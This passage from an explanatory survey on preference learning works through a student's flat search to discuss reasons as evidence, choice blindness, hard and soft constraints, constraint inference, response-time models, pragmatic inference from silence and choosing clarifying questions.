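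As in the method of Bobu and colleagues, a neural network converts each robot movement into a list of numbers, φ. A language model, which stays fixed during training, converts the description of the task and the person's reason into lists of the same length. The reward for a movement is the inner product of φ with the list for the task, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If ψ is the list for the reason, the method splits φ in two:

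aligned part = (φ·ψ ÷ ψ·ψ) × ψ

remainder = φ − aligned part

The aligned part points in the same direction as the reason, and the remainder is at right angles to it. The reward splits into two parts in the same way, and training adjusts the network with three aims:

1. The aligned part of the reward should predict the person's choice by itself, according to the Bradley–Terry model.
2. The remainder should not explain the choice. A strict version of the method penalises any difference between the remainders of the two movements. A looser version only pushes for the difference in the aligned part to be the larger one.
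3. The aligned part should not take over the whole reward, so a penalty applies when its share goes above a set limit.

Suppose a system ignores rent and describes a flat by two numbers. The first is 1 if the flat is near and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it is unfurnished and 0 otherwise. The reward is their sum, so o4 scores 2 and o1 scores 0. If "I can walk to class" points in the direction of the first number, the aligned part and the remainder each account for one point of the difference. The strict version would change the network until furnishing added nothing to the difference in reward between the two flats, which is right under H2 but wrong under H3. The looser version would only make nearness count for more than furnishing.

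Hwang and colleagues tested the method on training data in which an irrelevant background colour correlated with the preferred behaviour. A simulated robot pushed a puck towards a goal, and the better movements always had a blue background and the worse ones a grey background. A second task added a wall in the way and reversed the colours. The researchers then swapped the colours and counted how often each model still identified the better movement.

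| | Push | Push past a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one model per task | 23% | 11% |
| Choices only, one model for both tasks | 37% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons, strict version | 71% | 76% |
| Choices and reasons, looser version | 79% | 90% |

The models without reasons did far worse than chance, so they mostly relied on the background. Sharing a model across two tasks with opposite colours helped only a little. The looser version did best, probably because each task had four or five different reasons and the better movements could be better in several ways at once.

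The strict version did best when there was only one reason. In that test, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube always had the same colour within a task. After the colours changed, the strict version was right 82% of the time on picking up a cube, compared with 60% for a shared model without reasons and 62% for a simpler method that used the reasons but not the second aim. When the researchers removed the second aim from their own method, its average accuracy on two tasks fell from 87% to 73%, just above the 71% of the shared model without reasons. The reason therefore seems to help mainly by showing the model what to ignore.

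People wouldn't have to explain every choice. The strict version still got 78% on the same task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Using 16 different wordings of the reason instead of one raised its accuracy to 87%.

However, both the choices and the reasons were synthetic. In the cube test, the reason was always that the cube was larger, which was always true. In the puck test, a program picked the reasons from the components of the true reward, most often picking those that most favoured the chosen movement. Such reasons can be incomplete, but they are rarely false. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy and expensive to collect. A false reason could badly mislead the network, because the second aim would train it to ignore what the person cared about.

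### From reasons to principles

A reason can also apply to cases beyond the one it explains. Some developers train chatbots on a constitution, a written list of principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) builds such a list partly from people's justifications. One of its examples shows why choices alone may not be enough. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two replies politely ask what this means. The person judging them prefers the longer reply, so an observer might guess that she wanted more detail, but she wrote that the shorter reply seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

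A language model rewrites each justification as a general principle. The method then groups similar principles and has a language model summarise each group. Finally, a language model applies each summary to the original pairs of replies, and the method keeps the summaries that best predict what people chose. This last step is useful because it removes principles that sound good but don't match people's behaviour.

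Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the resulting list of ten principles next to a list inferred from choices alone, and 41 of them personally preferred the new one. But only five of its principles came from justifications. The other five came from a survey in which people described the values they wanted AI systems to follow, and may well account for the preference. Everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness when explaining their vote preferred the new list, but each of those themes appeared in fewer than 3% of the justifications. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, the only significant difference was in fairness, and it favoured the choices-only list. So the study doesn't show that reasons lead to better principles than choices do.

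### When people are wrong about their reasons

All of these methods assume that people have some idea why they chose what they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one example, shoppers judged a row of identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they gave reasons like the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain a choice by working out what could plausibly have caused it, so their explanations are right when the real cause is also a plausible one.

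This conclusion is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking example mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. Earlier critics objected to the statistics in several of the supporting studies, and a reanalysis of one study found that people did have access to their reasons. The stockings were also an unusual case because there were no differences between them for a shopper to report.

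Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested people's explanations more directly. They showed participants photographs of two women and asked which one was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the reasons. Participants often failed to notice the swap and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as the genuine ones. A system therefore can't rely on how sure a person sounds to recognise an invented reason.

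The choice between the faces was close. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* reports that an independent group had judged the two women equally attractive. But people don't invent reasons only when they have no strong preference. In a later experiment with jam and tea, the same researchers found that people detected no more than a third of the swaps, and missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

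Giving reasons can also change the choice. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson et al., 1993), students chose a poster to take home, and some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Those who gave reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster instead of an art print, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Perhaps it is easier to say what is good about a humorous poster than about an art print, and the students gave too much weight to what they could put into words. Similarly, a student who has to justify her choice of flat might pick the one with the shortest walk over one where she would have felt at home.

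Asking for the reason after the choice should reduce this problem. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of app screens. Thirteen of them later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They could revise each choice as they wrote their 1,378 explanations, but they left 92.7% of the choices unchanged. So explaining a choice afterwards doesn't seem to change it often, even in matters of taste. But the participants could see their original choices, and some may have just defended them, as people in the choice-blindness experiment defended faces they had never picked.

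Their explanations were also fairly consistent. The researchers scored how much each person emphasised one quality over another, and compared the scores from random halves of the material. The correlation was 0.92 for readability against visual polish and 0.84 for simple against complete screens, but only 0.53 for light against dark colours. People who made up their reasons at random wouldn't be so consistent, although people with a fixed but mistaken theory of their own taste would be.

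In a further test, 12 new people described their taste in writing and then made eight choices between screens. One system used the choices to pick from a set of newly generated screens, and a language model used the descriptions to pick from the same set. The picks based on choices won 60% of their comparisons, and those based on descriptions won 51%. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' earlier finding that a few comparisons worked better than written instructions.

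But it isn't strong evidence against reasons. A general description is different from a reason for a particular choice, and the considerations people mentioned depended on the screens in front of them. For example, readability came up more for a reading app. The system that used choices also drew on the 20 earlier participants. In a test on existing data, eight answers from a new person raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 62%, so much of its advantage may have come from other people's choices.

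### Treating a reason as noisy evidence

A system can learn from a reason without believing it. Suppose it considers the student equally likely to be the informative speaker from the start of this section or the one who says whatever sounds sensible. The probability that she says "I can walk to class" is then the average of the two speakers' probabilities, which is 0.2 under H1, 0.6 under H2 and 0.375 under H3. Later she picks o3 over o6, although o6 is much nearer, which would be surprising if she cared only about her walk.

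| What the system assumes about her | H1, H2, H3 after the remark | H1, H2, H3 after the choice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Her reasons are informative | 0.08, 0.62, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.04, 0.72 |
| She says what sounds sensible | 0.29, 0.38, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.01, 0.46 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.17, 0.51, 0.32 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 |

The choice nearly rules out H2 whatever the system assumed, so trusting the remark too much did no lasting harm to its estimate of H2. That excess trust still affects whether H1 or H3 ends up more probable. The system can also learn how much to trust her. In the last row, the probability that she is the informative speaker falls from 0.55 after the remark to 0.42 after the choice, so the system will give her next reason a little less weight.

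This seems a good answer to the claim that people's reasons are too unreliable to use. The pilot study by Basu and colleagues also provides some direct evidence for it. The features people named fitted their estimated weights much better than random answers would have, though only a few people took part. A reason can also be useful without being the true cause of a choice. Even if the student picked o4 because it was at the top of the list, "I can walk to class" may accurately describe what she wants from a flat, which is what the system needs to know.

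This answer is weaker when the errors all point the same way. Suppose she says "I can walk to class" about five different flats because it always sounds reasonable. A system that trusted her and treated the five remarks as independent evidence would put H2 at 97%. Later choices can correct this only if they distinguish between the hypotheses. Choosing o4 over o1 again would not, so the system would have to look for pairs like o3 and o6, where her stated reason and its rivals predict different choices. It could also show her what it has inferred and let her correct it, but her correction would be another report about herself.

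Some influences will never appear among her reasons. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people mention causes that seem plausible to them, and few would say they chose a flat because it was first on the list or had a flattering photograph. The system could detect such an influence by shuffling the list or changing the photographs and checking whether her choices change, but not by giving her reasons less weight.

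## How should constraints and time limits change the inference?

A student looking for a flat may say "nothing over 700 francs", "at least 30 square metres" and "I have to sign by Friday" without giving reasons. A system can check each limit against an advert, but it is harder to tell how strictly she means the limit, how long it will apply, and what her earlier choices show if she made them under it.

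### Hard and soft constraints

Unlike a soft constraint, a hard constraint removes every option that fails it. Suppose the adverts also give sizes, and the student needs an unfurnished flat near the university (H3) with at least 30 square metres. o4 has 29 square metres and o7 has 45. If the size is a hard constraint, it rules out o4 and she gets o7, which costs 200 francs a month more.

She may well be happy with 29. A soft constraint with a tolerance down to 25 square metres could use this function:

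satisfaction = 1 from 30 square metres upwards, (size − 25) ÷ 5 between 25 and 30, and 0 below 25

If failing the constraint completely costs 5 points, a flat loses 5 × (1 − satisfaction).

| Size of o4 | Satisfaction | Score of o4 | Score of o7 | Choice if soft | Choice if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 4 | 2 | o4 | o4 |
| 29 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | o4 | o7 |
| 28 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | tie | o7 |
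| 26 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | o7 | o7 |

A flat of 20 square metres would lose 5 points but stay on the list. If she couldn't live in a flat that small, she also has a hard constraint at 25 square metres.

Hard constraints can leave a system with nothing to show. No flat on the list is unfurnished, within 10 minutes and at most 550 francs. A system that treats the rent limit as soft can still offer o4, which is 50 francs over, but that helps only if she could find another 50 francs. If the system only shows flats, treating the limit as soft seems the better default, because she can skip a flat she can't afford. A system that signs leases for her should treat a spending limit as hard until she says otherwise.

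*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) gives the example of a house buyer who states all her wishes at once: a safe area, a garden if there are no parks nearby, a metro station within walking distance, a maximum budget of 300,000 euros and several others. The paper turns each wish into a logical formula that a house either satisfies or doesn't. If every formula has to hold, the formulas are all hard constraints. The softer version gives each formula a weight and looks for the house whose satisfied formulas have the largest total weight.

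As Campigotto and colleagues say, only a very clear-headed person could state such a request. Their algorithm, CLEO, therefore learns the weights from comparisons between pairs of options. It considers combinations of conditions up to a certain size and favours models in which most weights are zero. That would let it find a feature like "unfurnished and near" even if no designer knew about the dependence in advance. Expressing a tolerance takes more than one yes-or-no formula. For example, five formulas worth one point each, for at least 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30 square metres, give the same scores as the function above for whole numbers of square metres.

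### From a chat message to a constraint

Few people will write formulas, so *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write them for meeting scheduling. First, 64 employees of a technology company kept diaries of the meetings they arranged, which contained 211 preferences about 114 meetings. Just over half concerned the day or time of day, but others involved breaks between meetings, the importance of particular attendees, or picking up a child. A form with fixed fields would have missed many of these.

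Their system, MeetMate, handles a message such as "I have to meet before 11am" in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the current list of constraints, and decides what to do. It can add a constraint, delete one, change its priority, reply to the user or ask for new suggestions.
2. For a new constraint, another call to the model checks whether the system has the necessary information. It has no weather data, for instance, so it can't schedule a meeting for a sunny day.
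3. The model then writes a short Python function that returns true or false for any proposed time.
4. Ordinary code tries every possible time and picks the one with the highest total weight of satisfied constraints.

A constraint's wording affects its priority. In one example, a constraint that the user says she needs goes to the top of the list, and the same constraint with "if possible" goes to fourth place. The system sets the weights so that each constraint outweighs all those below it combined. This spares people from choosing numbers, but it rules out trade-offs. Suppose the student's list is "unfurnished", then "within 10 minutes", then "at most 700 francs if possible", with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If o4 is no longer available, o7 wins with a score of 6 to o3's 5, and it would still win if its rent were 3,000 francs.

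Lawless and colleagues tested the checking and coding steps on preferences from the diaries, comparing the generated functions with ones software engineers wrote. They also tried having the model rephrase each request as a short constraint first.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3, rephrased | GPT-4 | GPT-4, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether it had the information | 77.9% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 79.8% |
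| Code loaded without an error | 90.7% | 95.3% | 93.4% | 97.2% |
| Accepted times that were in fact suitable | 94.6% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Suitable times that the code accepted | 86.0% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.0% |

These models are old, and current ones probably write better code, but small errors add up. If five constraints each accept 94% of the suitable times and their errors are independent, about 27% of the suitable times fail at least one constraint. Hard constraints would remove all of those times from the list. MeetMate's weights only move them down, which is another reason to use soft constraints when a machine does the translating.

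The models were worst at recognizing when they lacked information, and were wrong about this roughly one time in five even with rephrasing. In a flat search, a model could make this error by writing a function for "quiet" when the adverts contain nothing about noise. People also had no access to the list of priorities, which Lawless and colleagues consider a weakness. A student who could read "must be unfurnished, priority 1" could correct a mistranslation before it made her miss out on a flat.

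### For now or for good

Rephrasing helped because the models had trouble with long sentences that included a reason. But the reason often shows how long a constraint will last, which is hard to tell from the constraint alone. One participant in the diary study wanted Tuesday or Wednesday because the team needed a day to prepare. This constraint applies only to that meeting. Another couldn't meet before 10 because they took the children somewhere before work, and this constraint probably applies for years.

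MeetMate can safely drop the reason because it builds a new list for each meeting, but a system with long-term memory needs to keep it. Suppose a student normally needs only an unfurnished flat (H1), but she has injured her knee and says she must live within 10 minutes of the university. If the system stores this as a lasting preference, it will treat her as an H3 student in next year's search. If o4 is no longer available, it would then recommend o7 at 800 francs a month over o3 at 600, and she would pay an extra 200 francs a month even though her knee had healed.

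A temporary constraint should therefore filter the current list and leave the stored preferences unchanged, as DIVA's filter did for someone in the mood for a crime film. If the system keeps the constraint, it should also keep the reason and an end date. When neither is clear, asking "Is that just for this search?" takes little effort compared with committing to a year's rent.

### Limits that nobody states

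People also follow limits that they never mention. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such limits from behaviour. They assume that the system already knows the person's reward function R, and that she chooses among the options open to her with probability

P(option) = e^(β × R(option)) ÷ (sum of e^(β × R) over all open options)

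Here β measures how closely she follows her reward function. With two options and β at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A constraint removes options, so the remaining ones become more probable. The most likely constraint therefore removes the options with the highest total probability without removing anything the person chose.

Suppose the system knows only that the student prefers lower rents, and that she chose o3 from this list one year and o4 from the same list another year. Both are surprising choices when o1 costs 400 francs. With β at 1, these are some possible explanations:

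| Constraint | Flats it removes | Probability it removes | Resulting probability of o3, and of o4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 0.08 |
| No rooms | o1, o2 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Nothing furnished | o1, o2, o6 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Nothing over 10 minutes away | o1, o2, o3, o5 | not allowed, because she chose o3 | |

"Nothing furnished" comes out only slightly ahead of "no rooms", because the two differ only on o6, which she would rarely have chosen anyway at 700 francs.

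A rule against every flat except o3 and o4 would fit even better, at 0.5 each, but it would be absurd. To avoid such rules, Scobee and Sastry add one simple constraint at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set.

In one test of a method for inferring constraints from behaviour, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The reward function had been learned beforehand from people crossing the empty room. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, though it also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden. A constraint shows up in behaviour only if it stops people from doing something they would otherwise do. In a simulation, the method failed to find a ban on moving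 diagonally backwards, because hardly anyone would have moved that way anyway.

The method also requires that the person never broke the constraint. If the student had once spent a month in o1 because she had nowhere else to go, the method could no longer infer "nothing furnished" from her choices. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this problem and suggest relaxing the requirement.

### When a limit looks like a dislike

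According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so constraint inference methods generally take the reward function as given. That is a strong assumption in value learning, where the system is trying to learn the reward function.

Suppose the student wants a flat that is unfurnished and near, but can't pay more than 700 francs. She takes o3 over o7 because o7 costs 800. A system that doesn't know about the limit gives this choice a probability of 0.88 under H1 and 0.05 under H3. After three such choices, it would favour H1 by about 6,400 to 1 and wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about distance. If she later got a grant, the system would keep offering her flats that are too far away.

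A hypothesis that combines H3 with the rent limit explains all three choices perfectly, since o7 was never open to her. The system can find that hypothesis only if it is among the ones it considers, and even then her choices fit H1 almost as well. Offering a flat just below the limit would help distinguish the two hypotheses. If the system offers an unfurnished flat at 5 minutes for 690 francs, she will take it over o3 with a probability of 0.98 under H3 and 0.29 under H1. She could also just say "nothing over 700 francs". Volunteered constraints like this are useful because they let the system identify refusals that it shouldn't read as a matter of taste.

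### A deadline and a hurried choice

When a renter says "I have to sign by Friday", she sets a condition that any flat must meet. A flat whose landlord won't decide until Monday fails it, however good the flat is. The deadline belongs in the reward function for this search, and it changes what the system should do without changing how much she cares about furniture or distance.

For example, suppose she can sign for o7 now or wait for o4, which she may not get by Friday. Under H3, o7 scores 2 and o4 scores 4. If ending up with no flat would score −10, she should wait only if her chance of getting o4 is above 86%. Without a deadline, she could try for o4 and keep looking if she didn't get it.

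Another student has no deadline, but she looked at the adverts for two minutes between lectures. Her choices are therefore weaker evidence of what she wants from a flat, which the model can express with a lower β. Her hurry is not itself evidence about her preferences.

To see how much weaker, we can leave rent aside and give a flat a utility of 1 if it meets her need and 0 if it doesn't. She takes o3, which is unfurnished, over o6, which is near.

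| | Probability of this choice under H1, H2, H3 | Posterior for H1, H2, H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful choice, β = 3 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.03, 0.33 |
| Hurried choice, β = 0.5 | 0.62, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.25, 0.33 |

The careful choice favours H1 over H2 by e³, or about 20 to 1. The hurried one favours it by only 1.65 to 1.

A system that treats hurried choices as careful ones will be far too confident. If a hurried student who needs an unfurnished flat makes five choices like this one, most of them will be wrong about 28% of the time. In those cases, a system that assumed β = 3 would favour H2 by at least 20 to 1. With the right β, the same answers could favour H2 by as little as 1.65 to 1, and the system would have reason to ask again when she had more time.

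The two kinds of time limit often occur together, since a Friday deadline can make someone rush on Thursday. In that case, the system should apply the deadline to the flats and the lower β to Thursday's choices.

### Looking at only part of the problem

A lower β describes someone who makes random mistakes. But people in a hurry often choose sensibly from the few options they have looked at. The student might read the first three adverts and take the best of them. Under H3 that would be o3, although o4 is next on the list.

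If the system assumes she considered all seven flats and made no mistakes, only H1 can explain her choice, because o3 ties for first under H1 and loses to o4 under H2 and H3. If it assumes she read only three adverts, H1 and H3 are equally likely. If it gives equal probability to her having read three or all seven, H1 has a probability of 60% and H3 has 40%. A low β would have made the system less certain overall, whereas modelling how many adverts she read shows which specific conclusion her choice can't support.

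The system can also learn how far down the list she usually looks. If she always picks from the top, even when there are better flats further down, her choices are stronger evidence of her patience than of her taste.

Limited planning causes similar errors when a decision has later consequences. Suppose the student takes o1 because it is cheap, then finds that storing her own bed and desk costs 150 francs a month. A system that assumes she foresaw this will infer that she doesn't mind paying for storage. If it allows for the possibility that she considered only the rent, it will conclude that she made a mistake and should probably hear about storage costs next time. But a system with enough freedom to call choices mistakes can explain away any choice it disagrees with, so it needs independent evidence that she hadn't thought ahead, such as her surprise at the bill.

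### What the time she takes can reveal

The time a person takes to answer is also evidence. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model from psychology explains this by assuming that evidence for one option or the other builds up in a person's mind, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two barriers at a and −a. The drift u is the average speed and direction of this build-up, and it equals the difference in utility between the two options.

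*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version with these formulas. A choice counts as 1 for one option and −1 for the other.

probability of choosing the first option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2au))

expected choice = tanh(au)

expected time = (a ÷ u) × tanh(au)

Dividing the expected choice by the expected time cancels the tanh terms and leaves u ÷ a. So consistent, quick answers point to a strong preference.

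The student's choice of o4 over o1 told the system almost nothing about her needs, but the time she took could tell it more. Using the full scores with rent included, and letting one unit of time be ten seconds, the model gives:

| Student | u | a | Probability of choosing o4 | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 or H2, not in a hurry | 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.5 seconds |
| H3, not in a hurry | 8 | 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.6 seconds |
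| H1 or H2, in a hurry | 3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.5 seconds |

Under H3, o4 meets two needs instead of one, so she decides more than twice as fast. But the last row shows that a fast answer can mean either that she feels strongly or that she was in a rush, because hurrying lowers the barrier. The barrier is the amount of evidence she wants before she decides, and the product 2a plays the same role as β. To tell the two cases apart, the system needs either information about when she was in a rush or enough of her answers to measure how consistent they are.

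Li and colleagues estimate u ÷ a from average choices and average response times, then fit it to the options' features by linear regression. The ranking doesn't depend on a, as long as a stays the same from question to question. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to three existing datasets, including 42 people choosing between food gambles and 31 people choosing snacks. They then simulated these people's answers and gave a learning program a fixed number of seconds to find each person's favourite option.

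The program made fewer errors on all three datasets when it used response times as well as choices. The times helped when people had strong preferences, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak. Another strategy, which used only choices and concentrated on questions where people found the options nearly equal, did worse, partly because people take longer to answer those questions.

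These results are encouraging, but the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the program would probably do worse with real people. The participants in the snack data also answered each question ten times, which people looking for a flat would not be willing to do.

### Work since 2025

Later theory supports the idea that response times help most when choices are predictable. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the learning error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if only choices are used, but only polynomially if response times are used too. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new person from a few examples in the prompt. It shows that choices alone aren't enough to adapt to every possible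 person, and that adding response times removes this limitation if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

Response times can also correct a distortion in data from many people. Suppose 70 students prefer o3 to o7 by 2 points, and 30 prefer o7 by 6 points. With the barrier at 0.5, about 62 of the 100 will pick o3, although o7 is better on average by 0.4 points. The votes don't show that the minority cares more, but the response times do, because the minority answers more than twice as fast. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and times together are enough to recover the average preference, even with a single answer from each anonymous person. Their basic method assumes that everyone has the same barrier, which seems unlikely if some students are in a hurry. They also note that the standard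 datasets for training language models don't record response times yet.

The most direct test on such data, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025), had disappointing results. Because some people are slower than others, the method compares each person's answers only with that person's other answers. It ranks them from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order as a ranking of preference strength. This avoids assuming an exact relationship between seconds and utility. With simulated times, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a model trained on choices alone.

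Kaufmann and colleagues then tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. These times were not a useful signal of preference strength. They suggest this was because the workers also spent time rating the strength of their preferences, filling in categories and writing justifications. Agreement between workers was a much better signal, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. The method therefore works when the signal is good, but response times can't be assumed to provide a good signal.

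### Slow for other reasons

A student who takes 40 seconds to choose between o4 and o1 may be torn between them. Or she may be reading in a second language, or have looked up to check her tram stop. The model would infer a weak preference in each case.

Some of these problems can be fixed. Li and colleagues found that subtracting the time people spend taking in a question made little difference to their results. From the snack data, they discarded answers that took less than a fifth of a second or were far slower than average. They also suggest using eye tracking to detect when someone's attention has wandered. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* applies a similar approach to chatbot answers.

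This 2026 paper finds that mouse and gaze signals, including how long a person looks at each answer, matter more for predicting her preference than the length of the answers or which model wrote them. Length still interacts with those signals in complicated ways, since a longer answer takes longer to read whether or not she likes it.

A housing search usually involves one person and perhaps a dozen answers about adverts of different lengths, so there is little data to average over, and response times alone probably aren't very useful. A very fast answer is still a reasonable cue for the system to check whether the person had time to look at the advert. A remark like "I only had a minute" is worth recording next to the choice it applies to.

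## How can a system draw out context that people leave unsaid?

A student tells a housing system that she needs to be near the university, but doesn't mention furniture. She may not care about it, may have forgotten to mention it, or may not know that some flats come unfurnished. The system has to decide how much to infer from her silence and whether to ask her about furniture.

### What silence shows

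Suppose she could have said "near", "unfurnished" or both, and she only says what is true. "Near" rules out H1, under which distance doesn't matter to her. A system that takes the word literally infers nothing more, so it gives H2 (near) and H3 (near and unfurnished) a probability of one half each.

But a student who needed both would often have said so. The rational speech act model from linguistics allows for this by treating the speaker as someone who chooses her words to be informative. It works in three steps:

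1. Work out what a literal listener would conclude from each message. "Near" gives H3 a probability of 1/2, and so does "unfurnished", but "both" gives it a probability of 1.
2. Assume that the speaker chooses among the true messages in proportion to those probabilities. Under H3, she says "near" with a probability of 1/4, "unfurnished" with 1/4 and "both" with 1/2. Under H2, only "near" is true, so she is certain to say it.
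3. Apply Bayes' rule to what she actually said. "Near" is four times as likely under H2 as under H3, so H2 has a probability of 0.8 and H3 has 0.2.

The inference fails if she doesn't know that furnishing varies, because she would then say "near" under H3 as well. In that case, a probability of one half each is right after all. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes the same effect with the word "some", which normally suggests "not all", but much less so when the listener knows that the speaker has only partial knowledge.

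The question she was asked also matters. According to *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024), the same sentence can suggest "not all" in answer to one question but not another. If the system had asked how far away she could live, "near" would be a complete answer, and her silence about furniture would mean nothing.

| What the system assumes | Chance of "near" under H3 | H2 | H3 |
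|---|---|---|---|
| She knows that furnishing varies and chooses her words to be informative | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| There is an even chance that furnishing never crossed her mind | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| She doesn't know that furnishing varies | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She was only answering a question about distance | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The even chance is probably the most sensible default, since participants in Bond and colleagues' research left out nearly half of the objectives that mattered to them. Peng, Sun and colleagues assume that unmentioned features are irrelevant, which gives H2 a probability of 1, more than any row of the table supports. Silence is good evidence of indifference only when the person knew about the feature, had an occasion to mention it and would have bothered to do so.

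Conclusions drawn from silence also have to be easy to withdraw. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) presents 271 examples in which a later remark cancels what an earlier one implied. One speaker mentions living near the golf course, which suggests that they play there, then adds that the house is taking up their time. If the system had stored "furniture doesn't matter" as though the student had said it, a later remark about her bed would look like a contradiction. Storing it as a guess with a probability of 0.8 avoids this.

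### Which question to ask, and when to stop

The system could just ask, but it can't ask about everything. One way to choose a question is by how much information the answer should provide:

expected information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Here the uncertainty, in bits, is −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over the hypotheses. Before the student says anything, her three equally likely hypotheses have an uncertainty of 1.58 bits.

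| Question | Expected information |
|---|---|
| "Does it have to be unfurnished?" | 0.92 bits |
| "What do you need from a flat?", if she chooses her words to be informative | 0.98 bits |
| "What do you need from a flat?", if she never names more than one need | 0.67 bits |

The open question is slightly better if she answers it well and clearly worse if she doesn't. She might also mention her trumpet, which none of the three hypotheses includes, and these figures leave out that advantage.

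Information about the student is useful only if it could change what the system does. Suppose she has said "near", and H2 and H3 each have a probability of one half. While o4 is available, asking about furniture is pointless, because o4 is the best flat under both hypotheses.

If o4 has gone, the best choice without asking is o7, which scores −3 under H2 and 2 under H3, for an average of −0.5. If the system asks, it can offer o6 under H2 (−2) and o7 under H3 (2), for an average of 0. Asking is therefore worth half a point, or 50 francs a month. If the probabilities were 0.8 for H2 and 0.2 for H3, asking would be worth 80 francs a month, even though the system would be less uncertain about her. This is because o6 and o7 would be tied without her answer, and her answer would determine which to offer.

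Against this stands the effort of answering. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, write the trade-off as a total to be kept as small as possible:

α × the person's effort + β × the mismatch between what the system does and what she wants

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. On this view, the system should stop asking once her effort in answering the next question would outweigh the likely reduction in mismatch. A question that takes her ten seconds to answer is well worth asking if it saves her 600 francs over a year's lease. For a choice between two films tonight, there may be no question worth asking.

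### Letting a language model make up the questions

A formula for expected information needs a list of hypotheses and a list of questions. Li and colleagues avoid both with generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model writes the questions itself:

1. The model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, receives a description of the task and the conversation so far, and writes an informative question that is easy to answer.
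2. The person answers in as much or as little detail as she likes, and the model takes her answer into account when it writes the next question.
3. When the time is up, the model reads the whole conversation and predicts her verdict on new cases, giving each prediction as a probability.

They tried three kinds of question. The model could invent an example for the person to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open one such as what her hobbies are and why she enjoys them. (They had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself and lost track of the task.)

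In one example, someone describing the articles she likes writes that she enjoys science and dislikes finance. She mentions that she plays tennis and reads a lot about it only when the model asks about her hobbies. She had left this out only because it hadn't come to mind.

In the experiments, 388 people each spent five minutes on one task with one method. The tasks were:

- **Recommending articles:** the model predicted which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles the person would like.
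- **Moral reasoning:** it predicted whether she would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations.
- **Checking email addresses:** it predicted which of 54 addresses she would consider well formed.

For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. In the article task, others labelled real examples, which the system picked either at random or to cover a wide variety of topics. Li and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to each person's actual answers and how quickly this rose over the five minutes.

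Open questions beat all the alternatives on articles and email addresses, but only matched the written paragraphs on moral reasoning. The first version of the paper says in its summary of contributions that GATE methods outperform prompting and labelling. The version that Li, Tamkin and colleagues published in 2025 says that they "match or outperform" them, which fits the results better. With 20 to 30 people for each method on each task, the study could easily have missed a small difference on moral reasoning.

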